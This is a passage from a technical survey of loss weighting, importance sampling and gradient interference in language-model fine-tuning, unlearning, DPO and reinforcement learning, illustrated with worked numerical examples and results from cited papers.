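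The evidence for variance reduction is better in language models. *MARS* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that language model training rarely uses the random image changes, dropout and batch normalization that make SVRG hard to apply. Its method compares the gradients of the same batch at the current and previous parameters, so the reference point is never more than one step old. It also scales down the correction. A GPT-2 model trained with this method reached a loss of 2.58 after 28 billion tokens, whereas one trained with AdamW, the standard optimizer, needed 50 billion. *MARS-M* (Liu, Yuan and Gu, 2025) combined the method with Muon, a newer optimizer, and again reported lower losses.

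Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) independently compared 11 optimizers in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. MARS was among the best two for a model with 720 million parameters and batches of a million tokens, but it did poorly for a smaller model with batches of 16,000 tokens. Yin and colleagues likewise found their method worse than ordinary training when batches were small, perhaps because the old and new gradients are then less correlated. This is a drawback for fine-tuning, which uses small batches.

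### The expected step in a targeted change

In the earlier example with 5 target and 95 off-target tokens, the expected gradient was 5 along u, the wanted direction, and 9.5 along v, the unwanted one. Suppose the trainer uses importance sampling to draw one token at a time and gives the target tokens half of the total probability. Each target token then has probability 0.1, and each off-target token about 0.0053. To estimate the sum, the trainer divides by these probabilities, so a target token counts 10 times when drawn and an off-target token 190 times. The expected step is

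along u: 0.5 × 10 × 1 = 5

along v: 0.5 × 190 × 0.1 = 9.5

which is exactly the step from training on all the tokens equally. The trainer sees target tokens far more often and the model changes in the same way on average. Without the division, the expected step would be 0.5 along u and 0.05 along v. The ratio is now ten to one in favor of the target, but the improvement comes entirely from changing the objective.

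The sampling probabilities that minimize noise also depend on the length of each token's gradient, not on whether the token carries the behavior the trainer wants to change. If a model has memorized that Carmen Montenegro writes historical fiction, it predicts those words with near certainty, so p − o is close to zero and their gradients are short. An optimal sampler would therefore rarely draw them at first.

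Uniform and optimal sampling give the same expected step under plain gradient descent, but many trainers also clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length. With gradients of 9, 1, 1 and 1 and a limit of 5, uniform sampling gives steps of 5, 1, 1 and 1, which average 2. Optimal sampling always gives a step of 3, which is below the limit. Noise changes the average step here because clipping shrinks the rare large gradients. Importance sampling restores the average step for the chosen loss, including any off-target pull in that loss.

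### Whether noise changes the solution

Two training methods with the same expected step can end with different parameters. On a quadratic loss, ½θᵀHθ, any such difference is due to chance. The gradient is Hθ, so with zero-mean noise n the update is θ ← θ − η(Hθ + n). Averaging removes n, so the average θ follows the noise-free update. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani and colleagues, 2023) uses this to prove that noisy runs scatter around the noise-free path and that more noise raises the expected loss.

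The loss of a neural network is not quadratic and has many minima. Noise can move the parameters from a narrow minimum to a wide one, and several earlier studies found that networks in wide minima tend to do better on new data. Alain and colleagues suspected such an effect when ordinary training gave a lower test error than importance sampling in one of their two settings, though importance sampling gave the lower error in the other.

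Vyas and colleagues tested the effect of gradient noise by training the same models with different batch sizes, including a small GPT-2 model on web text. When the models went through a limited data set many times, small batches were worse at first but ended with better test performance. When every batch contained new data, larger batches were better at every step, and the noise had little lasting effect. When they switched such a run from small to large batches partway through, its loss quickly dropped and then followed the time-shifted curve of a run that had used large batches from the start.

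Unlearning usually resembles the repeated case, since the forget set is small and the trainer may go through it several times. Noise could therefore affect which solution an unlearning run reaches, and perhaps how much collateral damage it does. But Vyas and colleagues measured performance on new data of the same kind, which is weak evidence about whether a model keeps its other abilities. If noise did protect those abilities, importance sampling would be counterproductive because it reduces noise, and using smaller batches would be the simpler way to increase it.

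## What loss weights change, and when they stop mattering

Unlike importance sampling, loss weighting changes the objective. It may also change the finished model, depending on whether the weighted tokens compete with other tokens for probability.

### Two continuations of one context

Suppose a context occurs 100 times in the training text. Token A follows it 90 times, and an unwanted token B follows it 10 times. The trainer multiplies the loss on B by w. If the model gives B probability b and A the rest, the total loss is

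−90 log(1 − b) − 10w log b

Setting the derivative to zero gives 90/(1 − b) = 10w/b, and hence

b = 10w / (90 + 10w)

Suppose a context is followed by token A in 90 examples and token B in 10, and the loss on B is multiplied by a weight w. The optimal probability of B is then the same as if B had occurred 10w times. With w = 1, this is 10%, the rate in the data. A weight of 0.1 lowers it to 1.1%, and a weight of 9 raises it to 50%. A weight of zero drives B's probability toward zero, because the 90 examples of A still lower it.

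Statisticians often change the objective in this way to correct for training data that differ from the data the model will be used on later. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines the weight as the probability of an example in the later data divided by its probability in the training data. If B makes up 10% of the training text but will make up only 1% of the later text, its weight is 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and A's is 0.99/0.9 = 1.1. The weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the later text.

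Almost any positive weights fit this definition if the trainer can choose the target distribution afterwards. Direct preference optimization, for example, trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), short for token-level importance sampling for direct preference optimization, gives each token the weight k·exp(μr). Here k and μ are constants, and r is the log ratio, clipped to a fixed range, of the probabilities that two auxiliary models assign to the token. One model is biased toward good responses and the other toward bad ones.

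Liu, Bai and colleagues describe this as sampling from an ideal data set in which every token has the same expected reward. That data set is hypothetical and defined by the weights. The weights change the objective relative to the original pairs, just as the weight on B does, so the reported gains in harmlessness and helpfulness are not evidence that reducing sampling noise helps.

### Contexts that the model can tell apart

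Now suppose that A always follows one context and B always follows another. With a for the probability of A in the first context and b for that of B in the second, the loss is

−90 log a − 10w log b

The first term is lowest at a = 1 and the second at b = 1. A model that can tell the contexts apart can reach both, so the optimum is the same for every positive w, and the weight affects only how fast the model gets there.

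The table shows how b changes over time from 0.5, assuming a vocabulary of two tokens and very small gradient steps on the logits. One unit of time is how long b takes to reach 0.99 with a weight of 1.

| Training time | b with weight 1 | b with weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.999 |

A weight of 0.1 makes learning take ten times as long. Late in training, the gap by which B's logit exceeds A's is about 2.3 (ln 10) smaller than it would be with full weight. This shortfall stays constant while the logits keep growing, so it matters less and less. Only a weight of zero stops the model from learning B directly.

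Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found the same pattern in deep networks. They trained image classifiers to distinguish cats from dogs and weighted one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights strongly affected how many images the network labelled as dogs early in training, but no clear relation remained after 1,000 passes over the data. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, with each model's label decided by a vote of nine runs. Among single runs that differed only in their random starting point, 78% agreed. The effect of the weights also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize paraphrases.

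Xu, Ye and Ruan proved a version of this for linear classifiers in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). If the classifier can separate the training data perfectly, its parameters grow without limit, and their direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. That direction does not depend on the loss weights, as long as they stay between fixed positive bounds. For the part of the data the classifier cannot separate, the weighted loss has a single minimum whose position depends on the loss weights, as in the 90/10 example.

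The convergence can be very slow. Xu and colleagues' bound shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving it requires squaring t, for instance from a thousand to a million. A network can therefore fit its training data long before the loss weights stop mattering.

Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large parameters, restored some of the loss weights' effect, probably because it stops the logits from growing, so a constant difference between them stays important. Batch normalization also restored some of the effect, for reasons they could not determine, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. Stopping training early preserves the effect because it has not yet had time to fade.

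### Short fine-tuning runs

Fine-tuning a language model usually amounts to early stopping. Most of the experiments below pass over the data only once or twice, and loss weights matter a great deal at that stage.

Loss weights can stop mattering when a model trains for many passes over a small data set. Text often allows several continuations, as in the 90/10 example, but a long passage rarely occurs twice in a fine-tuning set. A large model can therefore treat nearly every position as a separate context and eventually fit every token. A weight of 0.1 on unwanted tokens might keep the model from learning them in one pass but not in fifty. A mask's effect would not fade with more passes, although the model could still pick up the unwanted behavior from other tokens.

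### A weight as a mixed target

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, give another description of what a weight between 0 and 1 does. The gradient at the logits for a token with weight w is w(p − o), where p is the predicted distribution and o the observed token. Rearranging gives

w(p − o) = p − [w·o + (1 − w)·p]

The right-hand side is the gradient for a full-weight token whose target is the distribution in brackets. Giving a token weight w is therefore equivalent to training at full weight on a target that mixes the observed token with the model's current prediction. In the earlier example, the model gave "Paris" 0.665, "Lagos" 0.245 and "Lima" 0.090, and the text continued with "Lagos". With a weight of 0.5, the target probabilities are 0.33, 0.62 and 0.05, in the same order. With a weight above 1 or below 0,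 some entries of the target can be negative, and in that case it is not a probability distribution.

The model's own prediction exerts no pull, because it moves with the model. If training on other tokens shifts the prediction at a masked position, the target shifts too, and nothing restores the old prediction. A KL penalty, by contrast, uses the original model's prediction q. Adding it with weight 1 − w gives

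w(p − o) + (1 − w)(p − q) = p − [w·o + (1 − w)·q]

and q stays fixed. A mask stops direct training on a token but does not protect the model's prediction at that position. A trainer who wants protection has to add it separately.

A nonnegative weight cannot reverse the push toward the observed token, as Li, He and colleagues proved, because the same gradient, w(p − o), is never positive at that token's logit. In the 90/10 context, masking B still lowers its probability, because the examples of A push it down. But if the model has already learned a bad habit, and the training text shows that habit every time the context occurs, no nonnegative weight directly lowers the habit's probability. The trainer then needs different text, a different target or a negative weight.

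Li, He and colleagues also point out that a weight influences what the model learns but cannot control how strongly a finished update applies. Their method, SCALE, fine-tunes a model normally, freezes the change, and then trains multipliers that can weaken, strengthen or reverse it at each token. It chooses the multipliers that make the model's predictions most confident, without using the correct answers. SCALE had the best average mathematics score on all three models tested. However, each reported score uses the best of 42 multiplier ranges, selected on the same tests, which favors SCALE over the methods it was compared with.

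### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Several recent methods base the weight on the model's probability for the observed token, which the rest of this section writes as p. The simplest is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*. Its weight is p itself, held fixed while computing the gradient, so the loss on a token is

−[p] log p

where the brackets mark the fixed factor.

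Wu and colleagues justify DFT by rewriting the ordinary gradient as an average over tokens drawn from the model. Only draws that match the observed token contribute, and these happen with probability p, so the average needs a factor of 1/p to equal the original gradient. They blame this factor for overfitting to unlikely tokens, and multiply by p to cancel it. But the factor is an importance sampling correction, and removing it changes the objective. Since p times the gradient of log p is the gradient of p, DFT maximizes the sum of the observed tokens' probabilities instead of the sum of their logarithms.

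In the 90/10 context, that sum is 90(1 − b) + 10b, which is largest at b = 0. DFT therefore eliminates the rarer continuation even though nobody marked it as unwanted, and it would also eliminate a rare continuation that the trainer wanted to keep.

Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. For all five, DFT led to a higher average score than ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average on five mathematics tests rose from 15.9% to 18.0% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 31.6% with DFT. On one set of olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered that model's score from 15.9% to 12.6%, while DFT raised it to 27.1%.

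Part of this advantage comes from how the models produced their answers. Wu and colleagues sampled each token from the model's distribution, which penalizes a model that keeps some probability on poor continuations. *InfoSFT* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) found that DFT made outputs almost deterministic. When the models always chose the most likely token, ordinary fine-tuning beat DFT on a 500-problem mathematics test for two of three models, including Llama-3.1-8B (24.0% against 15.5%). DFT still won on the third, Qwen2.5-Math-7B (65.4% against 53.4%).

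The evidence on retained ability is mixed. Li, He and colleagues fine-tuned three models on mathematics and averaged their scores on three general tests. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, DFT scored 0.7 points higher on one model, the same on the second and 2.6 points lower on the third. Both kinds of training raised all three models' scores on the general tests, so this was a weak test of forgetting.

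The effect of DFT's weights also does not fade with training as Byrd and Lipton observed. The weights can become arbitrarily small, so the theorem about bounded weights does not apply, and they change with the model. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) tracked token probabilities on held-out medical answers during a DFT run. Tokens that were likely under the original model soon had probabilities near 1, while the probabilities of the least likely fifth moved toward zero. A likely token gets a large weight, which makes it likelier and increases its weight again. To break this loop, Wang and colleagues computed the weights from a frozen copy of the original model, which improved medical accuracy under every weighting rule they tried.

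### InfoSFT

Sabbaghi and colleagues argue that DFT pays too little attention to unlikely tokens, which are often the ones that teach something new. They looked for the weights that bring a model closest to the distribution of expert responses for a given KL distance from the original model. The best rule compares the expert's probability for a token with the model's. Since the expert's probability is unknown, InfoSFT replaces it with a constant c:

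w = p · max(0, log[c/(1 − c)] − log[p/(1 − p)])

The default value of c is 0.93, close to the average probability that several models gave to the tokens in their own correct answers. Tokens with a probability above c get zero weight. The original formula would make those weights negative, which could train the model to avoid words such as "is" and "of".

The table compares the push on the observed token's logit, w(1 − p), under the three rules.

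| Model's probability p | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

InfoSFT was better than ordinary fine-tuning and DFT at mathematics on all three models, but it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when the new behavior was very unlikely at first. One experiment taught Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write out long reasoning between special markers, which the model almost never produced by itself. Its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 43.7% to 52.4% after two passes of ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy reached 47.5% with InfoSFT and fell to 38.1% with DFT, and the model didn't learn the new format with either weighted method. No rule based only on p, the probability the model gives a token, can distinguish an unfamiliar but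 useful token from a wrong one.

### VCORE

VCORE, from Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VCORE*, weights tokens by how much they help to reduce the overall loss. The score of a token is the inner product of its gradient with the gradient of the average loss:

sₜ = G · gₜ

Computing this directly would take a separate backward pass for every token. VCORE instead computes an unweighted gradient on a second batch, moves the parameters a tiny distance against it, and measures how much the loss on each token falls. The weights are then

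wₜ = α · exp(τsₜ) / Σⱼ exp(τsⱼ)

where τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Concentrating the weights makes the steps more variable, so the factor α rescales them to match the variance under uniform weights. If the scores are uncorrelated and one token out of n gets all the weight, α is 1/√n. In a run without α, the loss repeatedly jumped before recovering.

Gong and colleagues trained four models on long solutions to mathematics and programming problems. They also tested the models on questions from other subjects, which gives some indication of how much ability the models retained. The table shows average accuracy on those questions, in percent. In one comparison, they randomly dropped 80% of the solution tokens from the loss.

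| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DFT | Random dropping | VCORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.2 | 7.7 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.1 | 30.3 | 32.5 | 30.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.6 | 35.1 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.5 | 43.8 | 49.6 | 44.8 | 45.9 |

Only the Llama model lost ability. It lost 12.5 points under ordinary fine-tuning, of which VCORE recovered 1.9 and random dropping recovered 1.4. This result is unsurprising because VCORE selects tokens that reduce the training loss quickly, and its score has no term for what the trainer wants to preserve.

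### Low-perplexity tokens

The largest reported gains in retained ability come from a simple mask. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), the original model scores every token in the training text, and the trainer masks those with a perplexity above 2.5. A token's perplexity is 1 divided by its probability, so this masks tokens with a probability below 0.4, about a quarter of the text.

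Fine-tuning Gemma 2 IT 2B on short programming problems without a mask lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 38%. With the mask, those scores rose by 0.4%. But masking a random quarter of the tokens limited the drop to 8.6%, and masking the lowest-perplexity quarter limited it to 7.9%. Most of the benefit therefore did not depend on which tokens the trainer masked. The unmasked run also made the model worse at the programming problems it was trained on, which suggests that its learning rate was too high.

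Removing unlikely tokens can also remove what the trainer wants to teach. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 medical questions, using the original model to split the answer tokens into a more likely half and a less likely half. Training on the more likely half lowered accuracy on medical tests from 31.4% to 30.6%, while training on the less likely half raised it to 35.7%. Training on all tokens gave 33.4%.

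### Step size and Adam

A mask or weight usually changes the length of the gradient as well as its direction, so a comparison at a single learning rate may in fact be a comparison of step sizes.

In the low-perplexity experiments, unmasked training changed the parameters of Llama 3 8B Instruct by 17.75 (the length of the total change), compared with 0.55 with the mask. Without a mask, reducing the learning rate by a factor of 200 cut the average loss on other tasks from 34.7% to 1.6%.

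The choice of tokens seems to matter even when the parameters move about equally far, so step size does not explain all of the mask's effect. Wu, Tam and colleagues also trained without the mask, using dropout and weight decay, which shrinks parameters during training, to limit the parameter change to between 0.54 and 0.75. Scores on other tasks still fell by 3.5% to 11.2%, whereas they rose by 1.9% with the mask. How much the masked model learned is less clear. It improved by 3.1% on the programming task, but a run with a KL penalty improved by 2.2% even though its parameter change rounded to zero.

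A common precaution is to make the weights average 1. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) does this with weights that increase with the original model's loss ℓₜ:

wₜ = (1 − α) + α · ℓₜ / (average of ℓ over the response)

Here α sets how far the weights depart from uniform. The weighting keeps the average weight constant but can change the length of the gradient. Suppose nine tokens have probability 0.99 and one has probability 0.1. With α = 1, the likely tokens each get a weight of about 0.04 and the unlikely one gets 9.6. The gradient magnitudes at the ten observed tokens' logits add up to 0.99 without weights and to almost nine times as much with them.

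The optimizer complicates the comparison further. Adam and its variant AdamW keep a running average m of each parameter's gradient and a running average v of its square. The step is

η · m / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant. If every weight doubles, m doubles and v quadruples, so the step hardly changes. For the same reason, masking 95 of 100 tokens does not make an Adam step 95% shorter, because dividing by √v restores much of the lost length.

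This cancellation is only partial. With a common setting, v averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps, so weights that shrink during a short run still make the updates smaller. Adam also doesn't cancel differences in weight between tokens, or between the forget loss and the retain loss. Gong and colleagues derived VCORE for plain gradient descent but tested it with AdamW, where a constant α would have had almost no effect and only changes in α from batch to batch could matter much.

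The InfoSFT experiments on forgetting reduce the step-size problem by varying the learning rate. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,700 chemistry questions with ordinary fine-tuning, DFT and InfoSFT, using five learning rates and one or two passes. This gave ten models per method, and they plotted each model's chemistry accuracy against its average score on programming, instruction following and mathematics. InfoSFT had the best trade-off between the two, and the highest chemistry accuracy. On a second task, which tested the use of software tools, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning learned more than those trained with InfoSFT but also forgot more, and InfoSFT again had the better trade-off.

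## How a training step on one token affects others

Even the better weighting rules for fine-tuning involved a tradeoff between learning new skills and keeping old ones. This tradeoff arises within a single training step, because the same parameter update causes both the wanted and the unwanted changes in the model's predictions.

### From one context to another

Let context 1 be a position in the training text and context 2 any other context. A step on context 1 with learning rate η changes the parameters by −ηJ₁ᵀ(p₁ − o₁). As before, J₁ holds the derivatives of the logits, p₁ is the predicted distribution and o₁ marks the observed token. The logits in context 2 depend on the same parameters, so for a small step they change by

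Δz₂ ≈ −η · J₂J₁ᵀ · (p₁ − o₁)

The log probability of a token is its logit minus log Σₖ exp(zₖ). It therefore changes by the change in the token's own logit minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. For all tokens at once,

Δlog p₂ ≈ −η · (I − 1p₂ᵀ) · J₂J₁ᵀ · (p₁ − o₁)

where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones. The terms left out are of order η². Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, derives this formula and applies it to language models, partly in joint work with Danica Sutherland.

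The first factor, the softmax term, converts changes in logits into changes in log probabilities. The middle factor, called the kernel, measures how much the gradients in the two contexts overlap. Each of its entries is the inner product of the gradients of two logits, one in context 2 and one in context 1. If every entry is zero, training on context 1 doesn't change the predictions in context 2. The last factor is the error at the trained token.

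In one of Ren's examples, a network that reads handwritten digits takes one training step on an image of a 4. The step also raises the probability of "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but hardly changes it for a 0. In a language model, the effects of all the tokens in the training text add up. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, and considers only the first token of each response to keep the calculation manageable.

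### Two contexts with overlapping features

Suppose we train only the output layer, which computes the logits as z = Wh, where h is a list of features that the rest of the network produces for the context. The kernel then reduces to a single number, h₂·h₁. Let context 1 be "She was born in", with features (1, 0), and context 2 be a similar sentence about someone else, with features (0.6, 0.8). Since h₁·h₁ = 1 and h₂·h₁ = 0.6, a step on the first context moves the second context's logits 0.6 times as much as it moves the first's.

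The table follows the earlier step away from "Lagos". The person in context 2 really was born in Lagos.

| | Paris | Lagos | Lima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit change in context 1 | +0.665 | −0.755 | +0.090 |
| Logit change in context 2 | +0.399 | −0.453 | +0.054 |
| Probability in context 2 before the step | 0.200 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| Probability in context 2 after the step | 0.351 | 0.524 | 0.124 |

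A token's probability falls less when the model is nearly certain of it. If the model had given "Lagos" a probability of 0.99 in context 2, the same logit changes would have lowered it only to 0.98. Further steps would gradually remove this protection. When the earlier layers also train, the features change, and the overlap can be larger or smaller than 0.6.

### What a weight can change

A loss weight w multiplies the error at the trained token, so it scales that token's effects in every context by the same factor. With a weight of 0.1, both contexts in the example move a tenth as far, and the second still moves 0.6 times as far as the first. A small weight looks safer after a fixed number of steps only because learning is slower.

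Weights can only help by changing the mix of tokens. Let aₜ be the wanted effect of token t and bₜ its unwanted effect. The ratio of unwanted to wanted change is

Σₜ wₜbₜ / Σₜ wₜaₜ

If every aₜ is positive and no weight is negative, this is a weighted average of the individual ratios bₜ/aₜ, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

For example, suppose a target token has a wanted effect of 1 and an unwanted effect of 0.6, and each of nine off-target tokens has a wanted effect of 0.05 and an unwanted effect of 0.2. With equal weights, the wanted effects total 1.45 and the unwanted effects total 2.4, so the ratio of unwanted to wanted is about 1.7. Masking the nine off-target tokens lowers the ratio to 0.6, the lowest that nonnegative weights can achieve. To get below 0.6, the trainer has to add text with the opposite side effect, such as retain text about people born in Lagos, or change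 the direction of the update. Adam changes the direction by rescaling each parameter's update separately, but the rescaling doesn't depend on which effects the trainer wants.

### The squeezing effect

Pushing a token down also changes the probabilities of the other tokens in the same context. Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trainer pushes the third one down. The logits change in proportion to 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. The last row of the table shows the probabilities that would result if the other two tokens shared the freed probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

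| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| Logit change with learning rate 1 | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Probability after the step | 0.710 | 0.263 | 0.026 |
| Proportional sharing | 0.649 | 0.325 | 0.026 |

The second token loses probability even though its logit rises, as "Lima" did in the earlier step away from "Lagos". Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect, in which gradient ascent on one token moves probability toward whichever other token was already most likely.

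Squeezing is worse when the suppressed token is already rare. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.399 and 0.001, the same kind of step lowers the third token's probability by only 0.0008 but raises the first's by 0.048, almost all of which comes from the second. A forget loss with a saturation weight, which shrinks as the token's probability falls, weakens these late and mostly useless steps.

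Ren looked for squeezing in direct preference optimization (DPO), which pushes the probability of rejected responses down and that of preferred ones up. The experiments used Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. As DPO continued, the models gave less and less probability to the rejected responses, to the preferred ones, and even to strings of random words that never appeared in training. The lost probability went to a sequence made up of the model's most likely token at each position.

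If squeezing causes this, making the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts should help. Ren therefore fine-tuned a model on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. At that stage, its answers won about 47% of comparisons with those of a conventionally trained model, whether ChatGPT or Claude was the judge. After four passes of DPO, its win rate was 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

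Squeezing cancels if the trainer pushes one token down and another up equally hard in the same context. With o⁻ for the rejected token and o⁺ for the preferred one, the combined gradient is

(p − o⁺) − (p − o⁻) = o⁻ − o⁺

and p, which favored the likeliest token, drops out. In DPO the two responses share a context only up to the first token where they differ, so later pushes don't cancel. Ren simulated this with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and random sequences. Training on preferred sequences alone made the predictions flatter, and adding an equal number of rejected ones made them more peaked. *SPS* (2026) describes the same concentration in reinforcement learning.

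### Likelihood displacement

Preferred responses can also lose probability when p cancels exactly. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models on a single prompt with two single-token responses. They use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the preferred response's probability. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised those of "Maybe", "No" and "Never". Displacement was harmless in other cases, such as when "Yes" lost probability to the same word with a leading space or a lowercase "y".

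Razin and colleagues trace displacement to how the model represents tokens. Each token has an output vector, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the features of the context. Suppose the features are a single number and the output vectors are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". To favor "No" over "Never", training moves the features by the difference between their vectors, −1 − (−2) = 1. The logit of "Yes" then rises by 1, while those of "No" and "Never" fall by 1 and 2. "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains on both. Training also changes the output vectors in a way that raises the logit of "No", so displacement depends on which effect is larger.

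The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

A score computed from the model's features can identify the training pairs that cause the loss of refusals. The features are summed over each response, and the score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred responses. This selective weighting of whole examples worked because the score measures overlap inside the model. Scores based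 on shared words did not identify the harmful pairs.

### Unlikely tokens in reinforcement learning

Tokens with equal weights do not have equal influence, because the error at the observed token has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. For each question, the model writes several answers and a program scores them. Every token in an answer gets the same weight, called its advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the group's average and negative if below.

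Yang and colleagues proved that, for a given advantage, the size of a token's gradient lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M on logic puzzles and sorted the tokens by probability. Updating only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the probabilities of likely tokens more than updating the likely tokens themselves did. After an ordinary update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with positive advantages and probabilities above 0.75 had moved in the intended direction, because interference from unlikely tokens outweighed the likely tokens' own gradients.

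One remedy multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability and α is between 0 and 1. When α = 1, the weight is p, as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Another remedy updates the unlikely tokens first and the likely ones afterwards, so that the second update can correct side effects of the first. In a smaller model, the first remedy improved puzzle performance over plain GRPO by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%.

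In 2026 several papers qualified this result. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* points out that GRPO can reuse a batch of answers for several updates, and drops a token from an update once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction. The probabilities of unlikely tokens change most in relative terms, so GRPO drops those tokens most often. Yang and colleagues made two updates per batch, but with many more, the likely tokens dominate instead. This may explain why an earlier study that made 16 updates per batch got good results from the opposite approach, training only on tokens where the model was uncertain.

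Unlikely tokens also account for much of what the model learns. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. Replacing about 10% of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices was enough to match the trained model's accuracy on a mathematics competition. Even mildly filtering the least likely tokens out of the training answers lowered performance substantially. Giving unlikely tokens more weight raised it. The filter changed the answers as well as the gradients, so the weighting result is more direct evidence.

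The sign of the weight matters too. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that training collapsed when the trainer restricted updates on unlikely tokens with negative advantages. Those updates concentrate the model's predictions, much as squeezing does, and without them the predictions became too spread out. A token's gradient length therefore measures how much influence it has, but not whether that influence is good.

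### Changing the direction of the step

A trainer can also edit the update itself. In the example with features (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the step on context 1 moves the output layer along (1, 0). Removing the part of this vector that lies along the second context's features leaves

(1, 0) − 0.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48)

The inner product with the first context, (1, 0), is 0.64, so that context still moves 64% as far. The inner product with the second, (0.6, 0.8), is zero, so that context does not move. A loss weight of 0.64 would have moved the second context by 0.38.

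Gradient projection does this with whole gradients. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss the trainer minimizes in order to forget, and g_r the gradient of the retain loss. A step against g_f changes the retain loss by about −η g_f·g_r, which is an increase if the inner product is negative. In that case the trainer replaces g_f with

g_f − (g_f·g_r / |g_r|²) g_r

which is perpendicular to g_r. Yu and colleagues introduced this rule in 2020 as PCGrad, a method for training one network on several tasks, and Gradient Rectified Unlearning later applied the idea to forgetting. The price is slower forgetting. If the two gradients are almost exactly opposed, very little of the step remains.

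Projection protects only the average retain loss, which can stay unchanged while a step damages one retained fact and improves another. A well-trained model is also close to a minimum of its loss on ordinary text, so g_r is small and sampling noise can easily exceed it. The projection then removes a more or less random direction. A larger retain batch reduces this noise.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule, updating a parameter only if its forget and retain gradients have the same sign, which happens about half the time. Every remaining term in g_f·g_r is then positive, so a small step also lowers the retain loss. To reduce noise, they average the retain gradient over recent batches. The rule's effect depends on how the network's computation is distributed among its parameters. In the two-feature example, it would block the whole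 step, because the two gradients have opposite signs on every parameter the step would change.

MUDMAN also computes the forget gradient on a copy of the model that keeps relearning the forget set, and rescales that gradient to a constant length. Sondej and colleagues tested it on three models with 14 million to about 1 billion parameters, using either Python programming or molecular biology as the material to forget. An automated search tuned each method and rejected every run that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05 or, when the test was hazardous biology questions, lowered the MMLU score by more than one percentage point. The researchers then retrained the models on the forget text to measure how much of the knowledge returned. MUDMAN outperformed an adapted version of TAR, an earlier method, by 40%, and most of the improvement came from the sign rule.

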